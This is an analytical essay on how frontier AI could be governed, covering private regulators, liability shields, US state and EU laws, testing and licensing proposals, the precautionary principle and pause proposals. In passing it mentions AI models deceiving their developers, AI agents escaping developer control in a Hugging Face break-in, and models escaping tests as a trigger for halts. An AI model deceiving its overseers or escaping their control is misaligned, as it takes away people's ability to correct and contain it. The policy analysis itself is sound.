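If insurers can't assess what happens inside an AI company, a specialist inspector might be able to. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government set the outcomes it wants and private regulators devise the technical rules to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose and switch between them, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Government would check whether each regulator achieved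 the required outcomes and could revoke its licence if it didn't.

Private regulation works best when officials can observe the outcome. In banking, for example, a government could set thresholds for consumers' access to credit and count the loans. But officials can learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a clean record, so the government would have to judge private regulators partly by their methods. That requires much of the expertise it hoped they would supply.

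Private regulators could also attract customers by being lenient. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines this problem with a model in which AI companies and private regulators adapt to one another's behaviour. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe conduct works poorly, because companies adjust to how closely they are watched and the regulators then have little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught, though government must still discover the miss.

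Ball would let several private bodies compete under licences from a public commission, and developers could choose whether to take part. Each body would write its own safety standards and annually audit the developers it certifies. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but would bear the loss themselves if that person had no money.

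He would deter leniency through collective punishment. If the commission revokes a negligent body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, so careful companies have a reason to avoid lax inspectors. The threat is weaker in an industry with so few companies, because if one body had certified most frontier developers, the commission would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

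The invented release also suggests a problem with the voluntary bargain. Suppose that the accident would result from misuse, and that certification requires the $1 billion safeguard. Protection from lawsuits is worth only $0.5 billion to a company that could never pay the full damages, so that protection alone would not persuade it to seek certification. Ball also expects certification to help companies win corporate customers, but that advantage would have to be worth at least another $0.5 billion to make certification worthwhile.

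### What legislatures enacted

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that had Ball as a fellow and also funded Allen's study. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original bill offered a "certification shield", a defence against certain claims for developers whose systems an approved private body had certified. Lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and then removed the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys among the opponents of a later version. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

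Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance argued that they would add to a patchwork of rules. Because the legal benefit is so small, demand for verification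 will have to come mainly from customers, insurers and states such as Illinois that require audits.

Connecticut gave verification somewhat more weight in a law signed in June 2026. The law authorises up to five licensed verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and their findings will count as evidence in civil cases. Ohio's HB 628, still in committee in early August, would create a presumption against liability that a victim could overcome only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as misleading the verifier. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier and would block state laws on model development for three years.

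The European Union formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. It had extended its product liability rules to software and AI in 2024, but the older version of those rules had produced few successful claims.

These laws leave open whether a company will get an honest verdict from an inspector it chooses and pays. Weil compares private verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, whose customers shopped around for favourable ratings. Allen replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers will need public licences and their staff may not own shares in the companies they assess. This overstates the contrast, because US regulators had formally recognised certain rating agencies since 1975. California allows the assessed company to pay its verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Even so,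 a verifier would still want the company to hire it again. Inspectors may also depend on developers for resources other than fees. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that when the evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used $400,000 worth of model credits that OpenAI paid for.

### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes changing who owns the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One or more corporations would develop AGI, with shares open to investors around the world, protection against expropriation and stronger corporate governance. A government would set and enforce safety rules, boards and shareholders would oversee management, and investors would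 provide the money. Countries could add further international agreements if they wanted them.

Bostrom calls the open global investment model "basically the status quo" and says he offers it for comparison with other plans, not because he is strongly convinced of it. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, its main attraction is that it relies on property rights, which people have tested for much longer than any newly designed institution. It would also give foreigners a share of the profits, which might give them less reason to race or to sabotage the leading company.

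Wide ownership would correct the company's incentives only under demanding conditions. If everyone affected by the hypothetical release held shares in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose, the shareholders as a group would approve it only with the safeguard, because their interests would match society's. But people buy shares according to their wealth, and many could not afford any. Shareholders who live far from the accident would lose at most what they had invested, while the people it injured could lose much more.

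## The case for public institutions: testing, licensing and capacity

Liability, insurance and private inspection all depend on courts, legislators or licensing officials. Supporters of the institutional position want government to be able to examine frontier models itself, but they disagree about how far its powers should go and how soon it needs them.

### A ladder of public powers

From the lightest to the heaviest, the main powers are:

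1. Disclosure: a company must publish how it assesses and limits the risks of its models.
2. Incident reporting: it must tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong.
3. Independent audit: an outsider checks whether the company does what it says it does.
4. Testing before release: an outsider examines the model itself before customers can use it.
5. Licensing: nobody may release a model until an authority has approved it.
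6. Blocking and recall: an authority can stop a release or take a model out of use.

If officials do nothing, a model stays off the market under a licensing rule but goes on sale under a blocking power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and incident reporting. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and, every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of models they use internally. They have 15 days to report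 a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

This law defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model deceiving its developer can also count. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Representative Trahan's federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would drop the injury condition.

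New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and copies much of California's, but it shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the supervising office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office does not judge the model, so the requirement only resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and a year of penalties would total less than a thousandth of the revenue that brings a company under the rule. Legislators dropped a provision from an earlier version that, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, would have barred a developer from releasing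 a model that it had itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in July 2026 with SB 315. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily, but an audit can still expose one that breaks its promises, which a published plan alone cannot do.

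The European Union goes further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, puts the threshold for the EU AI Act's strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Officials can also apply these duties to smaller models. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Under the Act itself, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. Companies do not need a licence or other approval from the Commission before releasing a model.

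| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | Yes | 2 to 15 days | 15 days |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No | Yes |
| Outside testing | No | No | No | Under the code, with exceptions | Yes |
| Licensing | No | Filing only | No | No | No |
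| Blocking or recall | No | No | No | Recall | Yes |

At the federal level, American testing is voluntary. By June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. An executive order that month set up a wider voluntary scheme. In April, Anthropic decided to give its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. No authority could have compelled that decision, as CSIS notes, and a less cautious company could have released the model to everyone.

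### Aviation-style testing

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

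Amodei thinks the same rules would have been a mistake in 2023 or 2024. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this in its own safety policy, where following a fixed list of requirements can mean that 95% of the effort goes to items that matter very little. The company therefore supported transparency laws first. Amodei now says such measures "are not enough", because Mythos has shown that the cyber risk is real and he expects biological risks to follow.

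The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay is milder than the aviation comparison suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the aviation authority has certified its design. Under the version in Anthropic (2026), an agency could act only in four cases: the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Two suggested safeguards would stop the agency from relying on its own view of the risk and require it to go to court for any remedy. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons, but they could also prevent an agency from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed.

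OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the proposal's outside evaluator could not block a release, and that most of what the proposal needs to work has yet to be built. Anthropic also concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

### Radical optionality

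Winter and Bullock want governments to build these institutions before deciding how to use them. Their argument for radical optionality has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They define this as AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. There is profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and which policies would work best.
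3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to govern it will take years, so society cannot wait until it exists.

The uncertainty is a reason to avoid detailed rules now, but institutions take time to build, so there is also reason to start immediately. Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only a small chance of such systems, and says he won't try to persuade anyone who is certain that the predictions are hype.

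One objection to leaving AI to markets is that this position usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. If it does, the argument goes, government will intervene anyway, and an unprepared government is more likely to be harsh, incompetent or both. Even someone who dislikes regulation therefore has a reason to want capable regulators. The sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a fairly good example of this kind of intervention.

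Winter and Bullock reject the strictest precautionary rules because such rules ignore the harm regulation can do. They accept in theory that even a small chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh a large but finite benefit, but they doubt that this settles AI policy. They argue that authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies restricted it, and that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Both points are plausible, but they are guesses about a technology that Winter and Bullock describe as deeply unpredictable.

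Anticipatory governance means forecasting how a technology will develop and writing rules before it causes harm. Winter and Bullock see its appeal but think governments have been terrible at such forecasts. They also think rules are hard to change once officials and companies have organised around them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model with a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million, although the company's total spending was much higher.

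Current state laws have a similar weakness. CSIS found that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the 10²⁶ threshold, all made by xAI or OpenAI. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that some powerful models might fall below the threshold. California officials must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and revise the definition, as the EU partly does.

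They admit that their own strategy involves prediction, since it assumes that transformative AI may arrive and will have military uses. Someone also has to decide which experts to hire and what information to collect. But a wrong guess about staffing wastes public money, while a wrong rule can burden a whole industry for years.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock's programme starts by having companies publish what information they safely can and give the rest to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would later check both. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock also want to protect any employee who tells the government about a serious danger,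 even if no law has been broken, whereas California's new protections cover only staff who work on catastrophic risks.

The government also needs people who can understand what it receives. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They suggest faster hiring and a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Congress should establish the American center in statute and give it more money and a larger role in testing. The government should also write security standards for AI companies and require its contractors to meet them, because it cannot control a model that a foreign state has stolen.

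Some of their measures prepare for regulation more directly. One is the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. They also want governments to share test results with allies, and they oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has written its own.

Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting the money is still worth funding, because a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

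That depends on the size of the improvement. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $20 billion. To repay its cost a thousand times over in expectation, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. This is conceivable if the programme prevents a catastrophe, but not if it only slightly improves a form for reporting incidents. The argument is therefore stronger for a large total budget than for each item in it, especially because skilled staff and political capital are scarcer than money. Winter and Bullock do exclude measures that would do harm, and they concede that some safety rules slow innovation.

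### What a year's study is worth

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. In the earlier hypothetical release, society as a whole gains $10 billion but faces a 1% chance of a $2 trillion accident. Now suppose that the 1% is an average of two cases. The model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of having a flaw that creates a 10% risk of an accident. A year-long study costing $1 billion would show whether the model has the flaw.

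| | Model is harmless (90%) | Model is flawed (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$10 billion | −$190 billion | −$10 billion |
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Study, then decide | +$9 billion | −$1 billion | +$8 billion |

Without the study, the best choice is never to release the model, even though it is probably harmless. The study lets society use the model if it is harmless and avoid it if it is flawed. The calculation assumes that a year's delay postpones the benefits without reducing them.

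The company would not choose to pay for the study. It expects $2 billion from an immediate release, or $1.5 billion with capped liability, but $0.8 billion from paying for the study and releasing the model only if it is harmless.

Society gets the $8 billion gain only if someone can run the study, which takes specialists, access to the model, and a way to keep it off the market for a year. A government that starts recruiting when the model is finished can only allow its release now or block it. If the company can and does release the model whatever the study finds, society loses $11 billion instead of $10 billion.

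The study must also catch most flawed models to be worthwhile. The expected gain falls by $1.9 billion for every 10% of flawed models that testers wrongly pass, and disappears if they pass about 42%. Current tests miss some faults, as the experiment with warm-sounding models showed, so spending on better tests may be worth as much as a law requiring companies to take them.

Winter and Bullock's measures would supply the specialists and much of the access. They leave it less clear who could hold back a model in the meantime. Amodei's proposal fills that gap, but it depends on evaluators whom someone would first have to train and pay.

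### Objections to building capacity first

Regulators with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that collecting information or hiring experts gives officials little power to abuse. The first reply is weak if the politicians themselves would misuse the agencies. One reader of Bullock's essay cited a Supreme Court ruling of June 29, 2026, and took it to mean that the president can now fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. That would make it harder to keep an expert staff independent of politics.

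Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their programme because governments could abuse them. To them, the Department of War appeared to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency and that the problem has no full solution. One partial remedy would be to let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Leaving the powers out still has a drawback, because knowing that a model is dangerous does not help much if nobody can stop its release.

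Winter and Bullock also consider two objections about who should govern. The first is that agencies that can change rules quickly may bypass the public. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to resort to something much less democratic, such as a secret state project. The second is that private governance would be enough. They answer that the leading proposals for private regulators still need a competent public office to supervise them, and that a voluntary association cannot force a reckless company to comply. Their answer to the second objection seems right, for the reasons that apply to lenient inspectors.

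The capacity may also never be used. Winter and Bullock accept that most of it will have been redundant if AI progress stalls, but a fire brigade is still worth having in a year without fires. It would be worse if AI became dangerous and officials could not agree that it was time to regulate. Bullock admits that people will disagree about when regulation is necessary. An if-then rule would help, but he and Winter do not propose a specific trigger. Amodei thinks binding tests are needed now, while Winter and Bullock still regard such regulation as a later step.

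Winter and Bullock do not answer the objection about industry capture. Many of the experts they want to recruit would come from AI companies and might expect to return, and an emergency reserve of industry employees would worsen this conflict of interest. But an agency that can run its own tests depends less on what companies tell it, and public disclosure and whistleblowers would help outsiders notice when officials are too friendly to industry. The objection is therefore stronger against some ways of building capacity than against building capacity at all.

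Light rules may also suit companies because they postpone stricter ones. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside audits from their bills, in New York after fierce opposition. Later bills grew more alike once SB 53 had set a modest standard, which CSIS suggests may be a "lock-in effect". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill and recommended audits like those in Illinois, which leave companies to write the standards. Winter and Bullock's closest reply is that people who want stricter rules should support the light ones anyway, since a ban or treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That argument holds only if light rules do not replace stricter ones. The evidence on this is mixed, because Illinois went beyond California within a year.

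The objection about timing is the hardest to answer. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, yet their strategy may require it to act quickly once the danger is clear. Amodei thinks policymakers' early steps are already at least a year behind the technology. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and by then companies will probably have replaced most of the models they sell today. Congress could reduce the delay by giving an agency limited powers in advance and specifying when it may use them. But Congress would then have to agree on a blocking power now, while the danger is still in dispute.

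## The precautionary principle and its versions

The dispute over whether Congress should create a blocking power now is about what to do before proof exists, so waiting for proof cannot settle it. Each version of the precautionary principle is a rule for that situation and specifies a level of harm, a level of evidence and a response. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) gives the general form, which is that someone should take a stated measure against an outcome if it would be bad enough and is plausible enough.

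Changing any of the three parts changes the rule. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives two examples in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. The other would ban far less, because it would only require replacing an activity with a feasible alternative once there was some scientific evidence that the activity would cause such harm.

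### Weak, strong and European versions

German environmental policy adopted a forerunner of the precautionary principle in the 1970s. Governments had often ignored early warnings about a substance because nobody had proved it harmful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Three later statements of the principle show how much its versions differ.

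| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong: Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects still unproven | Take precautions, and make whoever proposes the activity bear the burden of proof |
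| European Commission, 2000 | Potentially negative effects | A scientific evaluation with inconclusive results | Take proportionate measures after comparing the costs and benefits of acting and not acting |

The Rio version removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls such weak versions a truism, but a useful one when companies demand certainty before anyone regulates them. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem. For AI, the weak version means that a developer can't rule out a proposal for testing just because no model has yet caused a catastrophe. It leaves open whether the response should be a disclosure rule or a ban. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence,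 with more research when the evidence is weak, disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. That would give officials a reason to move to stronger powers one step at a time.

The Wingspread Statement came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. How strict it is depends on what the proponent has to prove. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate subcommittee that risky activities should not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that they will not cause damage. No frontier developer could meet that standard. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) points out that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter after release. A developer might be able to show that the risk is below a stated level, but someone would have to choose that level.

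Sunstein considers the European version sensible, but he objects to the Commission's giving the protection of health priority over economic considerations, because a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense. Europe has not always been more cautious than the United States, which was less strict about hormones in beef but stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

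### Sunstein's paradox

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version. As he reads it, even a speculative risk to people's health, their safety or the environment calls for regulation, however much that costs. Every option carries some such risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so the strong version forbids them all. He therefore objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all". For example, a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market may also keep a useful diagnostic tool from patients, in which case the principle gives grounds both for and against the rule.

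He thinks people overlook this because they attend to only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so harm from a new product matters more to them than the benefits they would miss without it. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, so air crashes get more attention than heat waves.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. Most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the harms of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. This is a good answer in the asbestos case, but it works less well for AI, where both sides predict very large losses.

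Steel rejects two other replies. Requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't help if the evidence that the precaution would cause harm also meets it. Saying that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good doesn't help either, because regulating is itself a government action, so any harm it causes would fall under the weightier duty.

His own answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also recommend against. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

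Suppose officials adopt a rule that forbids anything for which there is credible scientific evidence of a threat to millions of lives. Evidence that a model helps people make pathogens would then justify withholding it. But if equally credible evidence showed that withholding it would leave millions exposed to a disease, the rule would forbid withholding too and could not justify a ban. Officials would need a milder measure that creates no comparable danger, such as giving the model only to vetted laboratories. If the medical case were only that AI might cure something one day, the ban would pass the consistency test. Giving the model only to vetted laboratories would still be more efficient if it dealt with the threat as well as a ban would.

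Steel's requirements therefore apply the same standard of evidence to hopes and fears. This resolves the paradox when the evidence is stronger on one side, but the principle does not settle the choice when the evidence is equally strong on both sides and no milder measure exists. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower principle for catastrophes, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper, applies it to the existential threat from AI.

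### Future people and infinite losses

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution a moral basis independent of environmental law. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that traditional ethics concerned people living at the same time, such as neighbours, friends and enemies, whereas modern technology has effects that accumulate, cannot be reversed, and reach people who do not yet exist. Because our power to act has outgrown our ability to predict the results, he made seeking knowledge a duty and recognising our ignorance part of ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he added that we should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life, and give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than optimistic ones.

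A regulator can act on a gloomy forecast without believing it, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This is a reply to critics who object that systematically favouring one kind of evidence distorts people's beliefs. Jonas's argument also exposes a gap in the market remedies for externalities, since people not yet born cannot sue a developer, refuse its product or buy its shares. But they would inherit AI's benefits as well as its harms, so concern for them does not automatically favour restraint.

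Counting future people makes even tiny risks look enormous. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people raises the figure to 10 billion. Under Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can produce trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than 10⁻³⁰ of starting a global catastrophe, so anyone who acted on such calculations could never leave the house. He prefers to argue from the danger to people now alive.

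The difficulty is worse if extinction counts as an infinite loss. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so a one-in-a-billion risk would be as bad as a certainty. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that this reasoning also counts against precautions, because they might lead to catastrophe too. In his example, cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a depression, militarist governments take power, and a nuclear war follows. A ban on AI could conceivably lead to nuclear war too. If both outcomes are infinitely bad, the calculation gives no way to tell which policy is worse, even if one is a million times more likely to end in disaster.

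Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss makes probabilities matter again. Another remedy is to ignore a threat until it passes a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster applies this test first, and only then accepts weaker evidence for greater harms. He argues that fears of 5G phone networks damaging people's health fail the test, however terrible the imagined damage. The test is harder to apply when nobody can tell whether a threat is plausible enough to pass. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for rules meant to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer, and the problem applies equally to the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe.

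### Applying maximin to a release

Maximin is the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities, so it is a natural way to formalize precaution. It can also be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

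In the hypothetical release, a $1 billion safeguard cuts the chance of a $2 trillion accident from 1% to 0.1%, which makes release worth $7 billion to society in expectation. Maximin still forbids it, because an accident remains possible and would leave society $1,991 billion worse off. The rule even ranks release with the safeguard slightly below release without it, because the safeguard makes an accident less likely but no smaller, and its cost adds to the loss.

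This verdict assumes that nothing terrible can happen if the company withholds the model. Suppose instead that a pandemic costing $3 trillion may arrive, and that the model might help stop it.

| What happens | Release with safeguard | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| No accident, no pandemic | +$9 billion | $0 |
| Accident, no pandemic | −$1,991 billion | $0 |
| No accident, and a pandemic that the model would stop | +$9 billion | −$3,000 billion |
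| Accident, and a pandemic that the model would not stop | −$4,991 billion | −$3,000 billion |

With only the first two rows, maximin requires withholding the model. Adding the third row reverses the answer, because the worst result of withholding is now worse than the worst result of release. Adding the fourth reverses it again. The answer depends on which possibilities someone thinks to list, and it would be the same whether the chance of a pandemic was one in ten or one in a billion.

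A related rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that another choice would have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Across all four rows, release could fall short by at most $1,991 billion and withholding by at most $3,009 billion, so minimax regret favours release, while maximin favours withholding. Philosophers have proposed both rules as the meaning of precaution, but Steel points out that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

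### Gardiner's conditions and frontier AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would use maximin only in restricted circumstances. Drawing on John Rawls, he set four conditions:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst cases.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

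Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it, and Gardiner's version gives little guidance when the conditions are not met. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule captures the idea, citing the varied precautions navigators take as a counterexample. The conditions are still useful for testing whether worst-case reasoning suits frontier AI.

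The first condition holds fairly well for an AI catastrophe. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, but he also says that no reliable estimates exist for the release of a new model. The hypothetical release fails this condition because it comes with a stated probability. Someone could still focus on its worst case by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, which makes sense even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude from pessimism about unknown probabilities.

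Extinction clearly meets the third condition. A $2 trillion loss meets it less clearly, since countries have recovered from costlier wars. On the fourth condition, the break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents escaping their developer's control is a realistic outcome, but not that such agents could cause a catastrophe.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. It holds only if withholding AI guarantees a tolerable result and the gains from going further matter little. A better model may seem a luxury to someone healthy and comfortable, but not to a patient with an incurable disease. One way to rescue the condition is to say that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This answers appeals to ordinary economic benefits, but it fails if AI might also prevent a disaster of the same kind.

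The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes that argument in a piece that Häggström discusses. Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that continued AI development causes extinction, because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would be just over 50%.

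The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh develops a similar point in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). One more slightly better model adds very little risk, so a precautionary rule would probably permit it and might require it for its benefits. The same rule would probably recommend caution if officials judged all such releases together. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge releases individually or together, and she expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change.

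Her argument makes Gardiner's conditions hard to meet together. The gain from a single release may be small enough to give up, but that is also when catastrophe is hardest to treat as a realistic outcome. Catastrophe becomes more realistic when officials consider all future releases together, but giving them all up could mean losing decades of medical and scientific progress. A delay of a few months fits the second condition better than permanent restraint because people give up much less, but the danger returns when the delay ends unless someone has used the time to make the model safer.

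## Pausing, slowing or banning frontier AI

Proposals for a "pause", "pacing" or a "ban" differ in several ways, though people often use these terms loosely. How a delay starts and what ends it affect whether anyone uses the time to make a model safer.

| | What triggers it | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A decision to stop now, whatever any particular model has done | A fixed period runs out | Companies, or governments if companies refuse |
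| Pacing | Each new model that advances the frontier | Nothing; development continues more slowly | Companies at first, then law and international agreement |
| Conditional halt | A specified event, such as a model escaping from a test | Developers fix the fault and show that the fix works | So far the company itself, though a regulator could |
| Ban | A law or treaty against a type of model | Proof of safety and public consent, or nothing | Courts, inspectors and, between countries, governments |

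A conditional halt is an if-then commitment in which the response is to stop. Pacing is the newest term. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour.

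### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused.

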